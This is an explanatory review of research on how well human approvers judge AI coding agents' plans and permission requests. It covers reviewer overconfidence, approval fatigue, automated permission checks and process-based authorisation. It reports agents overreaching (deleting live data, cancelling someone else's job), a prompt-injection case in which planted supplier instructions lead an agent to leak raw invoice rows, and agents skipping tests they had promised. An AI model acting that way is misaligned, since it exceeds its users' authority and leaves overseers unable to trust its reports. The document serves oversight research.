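People may also confuse knowing what a device is for with knowing how its parts make it work. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students to rate their understanding of 41 devices. Ratings averaged 5.37 out of 7 among students who saw pictures of whole devices and 4.22 among those who saw the parts exposed. Every device except the spray bottle got a lower rating with its parts exposed. The study measured only how much people thought they understood, so it doesn't show that the lower ratings were more accurate.

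Easy access to explanations can make the illusion of understanding worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may mistake what they could get from a search engine or an AI for what they already know. An approver who could ask the agent to explain any step might feel they understand the plan without having asked.

It is less clear what people learn from failing to explain something. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that after trying to explain how a zipper works, people also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Participants who only copied out a description of a room lowered their ratings too, in one experiment by about half as much as those who had explained something. Trying to explain seems to make people more modest about their knowledge in general. This helps if it leads them to check, but they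 may still not know what to check.

### When people notice that a problem is hard

The academics in Halford's study of interacting variables noticed that they were doing worse as the problems became more complex. According to the University of Queensland, their confidence fell along with their performance. Participants made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back."

Their confidence may still have been too high throughout. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* separates calibration from relative accuracy, which is whether people are more confident when they are right than when wrong. Relative accuracy matters more for deciding which forecasts to check. A company could adjust for overconfidence if every approver were overconfident by the same amount, but it can't use confidence to sort good forecasts from bad ones if approvers are equally confident in both.

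Halford's participants may have noticed the difficulty because they could see it, since each added variable meant more bars to compare. This fits Zemla and Corral's finding that people claimed to understand a device less when they could see more of its complexity. Rozenblit and Keil's data seem to conflict with it, because people rated their understanding higher for devices with a larger share of their parts in view. But Zemla and Corral point out that such devices usually have fewer parts, so they may really be easier to understand.

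People can be overconfident even when they have all the information they need. Suppose soup and crackers cost $4.50 together, and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. The crackers cost 25 cents, but many people think of 50 cents. According to *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, people who answer such problems wrongly are overconfident. In three of its four studies, people who answered correctly were more confident than on similar problems without a tempting wrong answer, presumably because they had noticed that answer and rejected it.

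Whether people get stuck may better explain when they notice the limits of their understanding. Halford's participants got stuck when they tried to complete a description and couldn't. People rating how well they understand a zipper haven't yet tried to explain it, and their ratings fall when they try. Someone who answers "50 cents" never gets stuck. This is an inference from separate studies, since no single experiment compared these cases.

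Mental simulation may produce a similar signal. Hamrick, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Think again?*, asked 320 people whether a bouncing ball would go through a hole. People took longer to answer when opinion was divided than when nearly everyone agreed. In the researchers' model, a person imagines the ball's path repeatedly until one answer is two runs ahead of the other. If each run has a probability p of ending with the ball in the hole, the average number of runs is

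runs = 2 / [p² + (1 − p)²]

This gives four runs when p is 0.5, about 2.4 when p is 0.9, and only two when every run ends the same way. The model's predicted times correlated at 0.67 with people's actual times. Much of that came from the number of times the ball bounced, and among scenes where that number was the same, the correlation was between 0.18 and 0.45. Hamrick and colleagues also measured hesitation, which may not match how confident people would say they were.

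If people do respond to disagreement among their simulations, they will still get no warning about anything that all the simulations leave out. An approver who hasn't thought of the quarterly report will leave it out of every simulation, so the simulations will agree.

Halford similarly warned that, outside the laboratory, an overloaded worker may go back to a simplified version of the task that leaves some aspects out. The simplified task may then feel manageable. In an earlier article from the University of Queensland (1998), he said that people too often recognise overload only after the event.

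### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people reviewing an agent's work can tell when they have missed something. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Participants could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass automatic checks before participants could move on, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

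Each person had six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. Two had a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. The other two had a silent defect, where the code was wrong but passed the checks. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

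Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed the defect. A company that re-examined every solution rated 3 or lower would have checked only nine of those 43.

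Average confidence was only slightly higher when people fixed the defect than when they missed it (4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first half of the study, and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second). Confidence was also a weak indicator of how hard a defect was to find. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing defect, with an average confidence of 4.50. Only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, but average confidence on that task was 4.08.

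Most people did check the code. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The biggest drop between stages came when people reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. Such a check, like counting rows in the storage plan, can pass whether or not the defect is there. In five cases people produced the evidence they needed but didn't see what it meant.

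People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code. When they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, compared with about 43%), which is consistent with stopping to read and think.

Beginner programmers fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Dissanayake and colleagues add that the less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident.

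Halfway through, the researchers showed people how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised defects more often. Practice may account for part of the gain, and one participant became more thorough after suspecting a trap in the questions, a suspicion that may not arise at work. Average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, and the researchers found no evidence that it had become better calibrated.

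A visible failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence that alertness fades this quickly is weak.

A larger study also found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that test whether a program's output is right. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, but their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. Average confidence rose from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25 with poor explanations, even though people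 judged less accurately with poor explanations than with good ones.

These studies test how people review existing code, which should be easier than forecasting. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could run the code, while someone approving a plan can't yet see its results. If people with that advantage couldn't tell when they had missed a defect, approvers have little reason to trust their confidence in a forecast. The comparison isn't exact, because passing checks may have reassured the reviewers, and approvers haven't seen anything pass. They may be less confident to begin with, unless the plan seems plausible enough to reassure them too. Neither study shows whether approvers would doubt the flawed plans rather than the sound ones.

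### Warning signs of a weak forecast

One sign of a weak forecast, even when the approver feels sure of it, is having checked less carefully than usual. Dissanayake and colleagues also asked people how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. The average rating was 4.14 when they caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. Comparing different people's ratings was not informative, so it is more useful for approvers to compare how thoroughly they checked with how thoroughly they usually check.

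Finding a plan easy to judge is a weaker sign of an accurate judgment than it seems. According to *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?*, people can't directly observe the quality of their own thinking, so they rely on cues such as effort, and often take greater effort as a sign that they know less. But in the silent-defect study, people who spent longer did better.

A step that the approver can't restate is another warning sign, and research on explanations supports this. *Reflecting on explanatory ability* (Johnson, Murphy and Messer, 2016) reports nine experiments in which people briefly considered how well they could explain something step by step before rating their understanding of it. For complex objects, this reduced overestimation nearly as much as writing a full explanation did, and it was 20 times faster. Meyers and colleagues suspect that some of the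 effect comes from rating the same thing twice.

The restatement has to say how the step works. Zemla and Corral describe an experiment in which people's ratings of how well they understood a political policy fell after they explained how it would work, but not after they listed reasons for it. Like a list of reasons, "the tool moves old tables to cheaper storage" gives the purpose of the copying step without explaining how it works. An approver who tries to say what the tool does with a text field that is too long for the new storage may discover that they don't know. Since failing to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand other things, the approver shouldn't assume that the step they couldn't explain is the faulty one.

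The approver should also be wary if they can't name a specific effect that would show a step had gone wrong. Some evidence for this comes from the silent-defect study, where people fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 tasks where they examined a specific risk, but in only two of the other 31. Better programmers are probably better at both thinking of risks and fixing code, so naming a risk may not explain the whole difference. For the deletion in the storage plan, an approver could ask who would notice a loss first and what they would see, since "something might break" is too vague to test.

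Of the warning signs, a result's dependence on something out of view has the least direct evidence behind it. Zemla and Corral's students were more confident when a device's parts were hidden, which suggests that people don't become cautious just because they can't see everything. None of these studies tested whether approvers judge plans better when they look for hidden dependencies. Looking for something one hasn't thought of is also hard, so it may be easier to ask what has to be true outside the plan for a step to be safe. An approver who expects the deletion to go well is assuming either that the copies are complete or that the full backups will last long enough, and the plan gives no evidence for either.

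## How well people judge agents' actions and plans before they run

Overconfidence would do less damage if approvers were usually right. To test whether they are, several studies showed people an agent's action or plan, asked them to allow or refuse it, and counted the bad ones they allowed.

A person can allow a bad action because they didn't read the request, or because they read it and didn't foresee what the action would do. Approval rates don't distinguish between these failures, which need different remedies. Someone who has stopped reading may need fewer requests, but someone who reads carefully and still misjudges the action needs better information, or a basis for approval that doesn't depend on predicting what the action will do.

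### One dangerous command

The largest of these studies mostly measures whether people read permission prompts. Before Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it.

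The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only six that they blocked, so letting either one veto a command would have raised the total only to 943.

The testers needed very little foresight to spot a clearly dangerous command, since they didn't have to trace a chain of steps, compare two deadlines or imagine a program that wasn't on the screen. The share they blocked also fell as they saw more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more. It is much more likely that they stopped reading than that they forgot what a destructive command does, and Anthropic suggests that approval becomes a habit.

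Long sessions can't fully explain the approvals, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may have brought the habit of approving commands from their own work. Others may have seen no reason to protect a test environment that held nothing of theirs, and a few may not have recognised the command. The 13.6% is therefore a poor guide to how often engineers would stop an agent about to wipe their own company's database. It also covers only dangerous commands, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%.

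Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the automated check for both kinds of mistake. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from sessions run by Anthropic staff, and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand. Most of the 1,053 testers don't seem to have been reviewing carefully, so their results don't show how a careful reviewer would compare with the check.

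### Skimming, and what approval rates leave out

People who use agents at work describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, about 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

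In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, provided that risky requests look risky. In the storage plan, it would lead an approver to focus on the deletion, but the fault is in the copying, which looks harmless and is what the approver expects to see.

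In Anthropic's data from real use, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't show that they judge plans well. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a perfect approver might refuse very few. Users may also reject a sound plan because they want a different design, a smaller change or more detail. Finding out whether they reject the right plans would require comparing the quality of rejected and accepted plans.

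Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users had chosen between the two modes, so the gap may partly reflect different kinds of work.

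In an experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some by setting rules in advance. People explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached, but the approvals alone don't show whether anyone read the requests.

### Four displays of the same requests

A harder test uses requests that a person can read carefully and still misjudge, as in this example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). A user asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

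Sending this file breaks the user's instruction only because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier. Nothing looks wrong with the request itself, because the user allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name.

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each one of four displays. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, which gave 960 decisions in total. Some unsafe requests were wrong in themselves, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, while others were wrong only because of earlier steps.

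| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The same, plus the action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts as the log display, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

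In the invoice case, the fourth display quotes the user's restriction. Just above the decision buttons, it shows a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. It highlights the earlier steps that support this statement, but the approver decides whether sending the attachment would break the restriction.

The short description showed neither the user's instructions nor what the agent had already done. Many of the mistakes people made with it therefore came from missing facts rather than from inattention or poor foresight. With the log, people had all the facts they needed and still approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests. Some may have skimmed it, but people with the log typically took more than twice as long as people with the short description. This suggests that most were reading it, and that many of their mistakes came from not connecting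 an early step with the request they were judging.

Stating the connection may have helped, but the evidence is uncertain. People with the fourth display approved ten fewer unsafe requests than people with the log. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Hossain and colleagues estimated the reduction at 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Only 20 people used each display, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Most of the overall improvement came from giving people the facts.

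When a violation depended on how several steps were connected, the fourth display, which stated the consequence, did no better than the log. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a chain that passes through several files, and that people may need a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

The volunteers also had to foresee much less than the approver of the storage plan. Sending a file causes any harm immediately, and the fourth display already described that effect. People only had to compare it with the user's instruction, but they still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

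For the deletion in the storage plan, a similar display could show that the copies are about to replace the originals and that the only check on them was a count of rows. This would give the approver a good reason to hesitate. But the display draws on the agent's recorded actions and the user's instructions, and the quarterly report appears in neither. The display also wouldn't show that text had been shortened, unless the copying tool recorded what it had cut.

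The statements in the experiment were also all correct, but when Hossain and colleagues tested the software meant to produce them, it detected 107 of 120 violations. It missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. An approver who relies on the statements might be less likely to notice a missed violation than someone reading the log.

### The cost of refusing good requests

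People with the fuller displays refused more safe requests as well as more unsafe ones, so the best display depends on how common unsafe requests are. Suppose that 5 in every 100 requests are unsafe and approvers make mistakes at the rates in the experiment.

With the short description, reviewers would approve about 2.75 of the 5 unsafe requests and refuse about 7.9 of the 95 good ones. With the consequence stated, they would approve about 1.2 of the unsafe requests and refuse about 13.5 of the good ones. Stating the consequence would therefore prevent roughly 1.5 unsafe runs and add roughly 5.5 wrong refusals, which is worthwhile if an unsafe run does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

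For any share of unsafe requests, the break-even point is

harm ÷ cost of a wrong refusal = [(1 − u) / u] × (r / a)

Here u is the share of requests that are unsafe, r is the increase in the share of good requests refused (5.8 percentage points), and a is the reduction in the share of unsafe requests approved (30.8 points). If 1 request in 100 is unsafe, the harm from approving an unsafe request has to be about 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, it has to be about 190 times as bad.

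These figures don't include the approver's time. The median decision took about 17 seconds longer with the fullest display than with the shortest, which would add roughly 28 minutes over 100 requests.

The calculation also assumes that people make mistakes at the same rates however rare unsafe requests are. In the experiment, half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had a reason to stay alert. Most of Anthropic's testers missed a single dangerous command among many routine ones. If approvers stop reading when almost everything is safe, a better display will prevent fewer unsafe runs than the calculation suggests, though approvers may also refuse fewer good requests.

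Even so, the fuller display looks worthwhile for a request to delete the original tables. Wrongly refusing the deletion costs the company a few more weeks of storage fees, while losing the full text could cost far more than 19 times that. The fuller display would usually not be worthwhile for a request to read one harmless file.

### Plans that look right

A plan gives people more information than a single request, but it can also be persuasive when it is wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent's plan was flawed for three tasks and good for the other three. Some people could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan, some could do both, and some could do neither.

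All participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. He and colleagues counted an answer as calibrated if the person trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. Depending on the task and the group, 75% to 97% of answers about good plans were calibrated, compared with 3% to 27% of answers about flawed ones. This gap mostly reflects people's tendency to say yes to any plan, rather than skill at recognizing good ones.

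The table shows this for the 63 people who could not edit the plan or step in while it ran. The trust figures are derived from their calibration scores.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currencies | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
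| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of people trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the good ones. Their trust was almost unrelated to how good the plan was. Trust was also a poor guide to the result, which depended on more than the plan. For example, the agent often repaid the credit card correctly despite a flawed plan.

The currency plan failed because one step contained two transactions and the agent could take only one action per step, so it carried out one and skipped the other. The tutorial had explained this rule, so participants could have foreseen the failure, but only by imagining how the agent, rather than a person, would carry out the plan.

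The trip plan was correct, but when the agent carried it out, it usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so nobody could have found the error by reading the plan. Among people who saw the same plan, 23% of those who also reviewed each action got a correct result, compared with 6% of those who couldn't step in. The reviewers could see the agent's choice on the screen, but most still didn't correct it.

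Inattention doesn't fully explain these results. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but lowered the average quality of all three good plans. On the alarm task, the two groups who could edit the plan got correct results 75% and 82% of the time, compared with 95% and 89% for the groups who couldn't. He and colleagues conclude that involving people while the agent works brings more consistent benefits than involving them in planning, though neither reliably improved results overall.

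The researchers suspect the plans misled people by being clear, orderly and apparently complete. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so the failure rates in the table are out of date. Newer agents should make fewer simple mistakes, but people may not have become better at spotting the mistakes that remain, because a stronger model may also write more convincing plans.

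### Plan review among software developers

Developers have more relevant experience than people recruited to book imaginary flights. At the software company Atlassian, engineers used an agent system called HULA, which wrote code only after an engineer approved its plan. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) report in *WAYPOINT* that the engineers approved 82% of its plans, but point out that approval doesn't establish how carefully anyone reviewed or understood a plan.

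Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners about how they review plans. Six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or moving straight past them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. They often had a reason, such as being able to undo the changes or intending to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Relying on a later check like this is reasonable when the plan can affect only the code.

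In another case, a practitioner described a plan that relied on a connection between two systems, but a network restriction made the connection impossible. Careful reading of the plan wouldn't have been enough to catch this, because the only record of the restriction was deep in another team's documentation. Another practitioner said that some constraints exist only "in someone's head".

Felder and colleagues built a tool called Waypoint in response. Its plans list the assumptions they rest on and the evidence for each, the alternatives the agent rejected, and the tests that will show whether each part works. They also identify the files and systems the agent couldn't inspect. Reviewers can comment on a line or reject an assumption, and the agent then revises the plan.

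Sixteen developers planned one new feature for a bookmark manager with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it, including the agent's revision time. With Waypoint, the developers made more requests for tests and evidence (20 compared with 6) and more often corrected or added to what the software should do (15 compared with 7). They made fewer requests about how the plan was laid out.

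With Waypoint, participants also felt more ready to let the agent proceed, rating their readiness 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38 without it. Their scores on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan didn't differ significantly, but with so few questions and participants, the quiz could easily have missed a real gain in understanding. The rise in readiness without a measured gain in knowledge fits the earlier evidence that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

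Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without human help. All the finished programs passed the researchers' tests, but so did 16 more that agents wrote without a plan. The tests therefore can't show whether reviewing a plan led to better software. One program passed even though the agent had left out the planned changes to the website and the mobile app.

The researchers also checked whether the agents had done what reviewers asked. With Waypoint, agents followed 31 of the 33 checkable requests that had made it into the plan. With the ordinary plan modes, they followed 11 of 18. Six of those seven failures involved tests, final checks or stages of work that the agent had promised and then skipped. The two sets contained different kinds of request, so the rates can't be compared directly. But the failures show that an approver can read a plan correctly, predict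 that it will work because it includes a check, and be wrong because the agent never runs the check.

### Pilots who approved automated proposals

Research on airline cockpits weakens the case that many of these mistakes happened because participants had little training or little to lose. Aviation researchers call it "management by consent" when an automated system proposes an action and waits for a person to agree, as an agent does when it asks for approval.

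In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to air traffic control instructions. In each scenario, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automated systems were about to carry it out incorrectly. The pilots often missed these conflicts and let the action go ahead, especially when they were short of time.

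The pilots did particularly badly when the problem was in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute the mistakes to poor feedback from the systems combined with the pilots' difficulty predicting what those systems would do next. The pilots had this difficulty even though they were trained to fly that aircraft.

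Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why people easily miss extra actions by automation. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the instruments that will confirm what they expect. For example, when a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the descent. This makes sense if the plane will now land from the opposite direction, but if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to respect those limits. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they have no reason to check for it.

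Looking in the right place doesn't always help either. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. In another study, pilots often followed risky suggestions from a flight-planning aid that hadn't accounted for where a storm was heading.

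Agents, too, do more than people expect. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent searched the list of jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, even though that job could have belonged to someone else. An approver who checked only that the agent was cancelling a job would have seen nothing wrong.

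## Checking how the agent works instead of what will happen

An approver who can't predict what a deletion will do can still find out who asked for it and whether anyone has opened one of the copies. A process check relies on facts like these about the past or present, which somebody can often look up.

Research on controlling agents suggests five questions to ask before an action runs:

1. Where did the instruction come from?
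2. Did someone with the authority to do so agree to this action?
3. What did the agent build the action's inputs from?
4. Which assumptions behind the action has anyone tested, and how?
5. Is the action about to run the one that the approver agreed to?

### What each question examines

An agent's instructions can come from its user, from the company that runs it, or from text it reads. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends separately tracing who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. This matters when, for example, a user lets an agent read their inbox and a stranger sends a message with instructions planted in it. If the agent follows those instructions, it uses the user's permissions for the stranger's purposes.

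The second question is harder when a request is vague. Anthropic instructs its automated check for Claude Code to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, on deliberately ambiguous requests, the check let through 70% of the unauthorised actions it evaluated and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

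Written rules leave less to interpretation. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a check of the form

authorise(action, agent, rules) → allow, deny or escalate

The decision doesn't use an AI model, so the same inputs always produce the same result. If the rules are unavailable or the agent's credentials have expired, the result is "deny".

The third question is where the details of an action came from. Suppose an agent asks to cancel "job abc123", which the user never mentioned. The agent may have found that name in a list, or it may have made it up. Anthropic's check can't distinguish these cases, because Anthropic hides the agent's own messages and the results of its commands from the check. Hiding this material keeps out planted instructions and persuasive excuses, and when Anthropic tried including it, the check became worse at catching agents that overreached.

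What a test can detect matters for the fourth question. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 500 small code changes that pass all of a program's existing tests but alter something its documentation promises. In one example, a program that should accept only exactly matching answers starts accepting answers with a similar meaning. Each change fails a new test written for the altered behaviour. The existing tests still pass because, like the row-count check in the storage plan, they don't examine what changed.

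Sun and colleagues asked eight AI models to find these changes, and no model scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any measure. The highest score was 0.61 on real coding sessions, where the models had to identify decisions that users later objected to. Grouping the evidence by what the code or the agent was doing improved most scores, but they remained far from perfect.

The fifth question matters because things can change between approval and execution. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose tying each approval to one exact action, including details such as the amount and the recipient, and checking the required evidence again just before the action runs. Missing, expired or conflicting evidence can't support an approval. In each of 100 trials of a version for money transfers, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single approval, and exactly one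 succeeded. They say their design doesn't establish that the evidence is true or that the outcome will be good.

An approval can also go out of date while the agent's general permissions stay the same. In an example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a trading agent has standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000. If the information behind the approval of one order changes, the agent may keep that permission, but software should reject the order at the moment it would take effect.

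### The storage plan under the five questions

The table applies the questions to step 4 of the storage plan, the deletion of the originals.

| Question | Answer | Does it expose the lost text? |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the instruction | The company asked for lower costs | No |
| Authority | The company never agreed to delete data | No, though it is a reason to stop |
| Inputs | A list of tables that nobody had read for 60 days | No, though it casts doubt on the list |
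| Tested assumptions | The agent counted rows, but nobody compared the text | Yes |
| Same action | The agent will delete exactly the tables on the list | No |

Asking whether the agent has the authority to delete the tables stops the plan but doesn't solve its main problem, which is that staff would lose the text. The agent would have to ask for permission, and a manager who sees the savings could easily give it.

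Asking about the inputs makes an approver more likely to think of the quarterly report, because seeing how the agent chose the tables may make them wonder about less frequent tasks. But they have to come up with that question themselves, since the list looks the same whether or not such a task exists.

To answer the fourth question, the approver has to write down what must be true for the deletion to be safe. One requirement is that the copies contain everything in the originals. Matching row counts support only part of this. Comparing a few of the longest entries would probably reveal the cut sentences.

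The fifth question reveals no problem if the agent deletes the tables immediately, but it would help reveal one if the agent waited six weeks after getting approval. By then staff would have read one of the tables for their quarterly report, so it would no longer belong on a list of unread tables. A check at the moment of deletion could catch this if it included checking again when people last read each table.

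### Does this avoid prediction?

Process checks appeal to people who doubt that approvers can forecast well. A forecast leaves out whatever the approver hasn't pictured, and the approver may feel confident in it anyway. But an approver can ask whether anyone has compared the text in a copy with the original, and get an answer, even if they can't imagine why it would matter.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that people can't meaningfully oversee an AI model's changes to a complex system's code in real time, because even the system's developers often don't understand what a change will affect. Developers can, however, test the changes or sometimes prove that they meet certain guarantees. If experts can't reliably predict a change's effects, a company gains little by requiring an approver to predict them.

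How an agent works can also matter regardless of the outcome. A company can reasonably object to an agent deleting company data without permission, even if nobody ever misses the data.

However, deciding which facts to check requires predicting what could go wrong and whether it would matter. An approver compares a copy's text, rather than its file name or creation date, because they think a copying tool might lose some of the text and that the loss would matter. The row count is also a process check, and somebody presumably chose it because they had imagined a copy with missing rows. It fails here because they hadn't imagined that sentences could go missing.

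Written rules also depend on predictions. A $10,000 limit on orders reflects someone's estimate of how much damage a bad order could do. Manheim and Homewood say that limits set in advance can replace human oversight only if designers have formally described all the relevant systems and situations. Engineers can do this for a car's fuel injector, but it is much harder for an agent that can use most of a company's software.

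The two sides are mostly discussing different questions. An approver can establish where an instruction came from, or whether an action has changed since approval, without forecasting anything. Deciding whether someone authorised an action requires interpreting what they meant, which is difficult but doesn't involve forecasting consequences. The fourth question does require prediction, because calling a test adequate means expecting steps that pass it to turn out well.

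A known record of good results can replace much of that prediction. Suppose a procedure has run n times without a failure, and each run has the same chance q of failing, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a clean record is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n

After 20 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. After 300, it is unlikely to be above 1%. The approver still assumes that the next run will resemble the earlier ones, but doesn't have to imagine how the tool works.

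Such a record is useful only if someone checked the earlier runs with a test that could have revealed the failure. An approver who knows only that the row counts matched in three hundred copies knows almost nothing about whether text was lost. The earlier runs must also be old enough for any delayed problems to have appeared.

The procedure must also have stayed the same. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes the checks a customer-support agent must pass before it emails a summary. Those checks establish the agent's identity and permissions, but not which AI model, tool descriptions or software versions it is using, so they would not detect that someone had replaced one of these components the day before. An approver who trusts a copying tool because of its record therefore needs to know whether anyone has updated it since.

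Without a record like this, an approver who calls a step sound is still forecasting its effects. Process checks can still improve on a forecast made at the moment of approval. The people who write the checks can spend days on them, consult engineers who know the system, and reuse them for many plans. They can also correct a check that misses something. After the quarterly report fails, for example, the company can require a comparison of the text before every later deletion, which will help even new staff who don't know about the incident.

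This benefit depends on people actually doing the check. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve decisions the system has already made can provide only a "veneer of human oversight". For example, an approver who ticks "assumptions tested" because the plan contains the word "compare" hasn't answered the fourth question.

### Plans and reports as evidence of the work

When the agent asks to delete the originals, it has already copied the tables and compared the row counts. The approver has to learn about those steps from a record, and the easiest one to read is the agent's own account.

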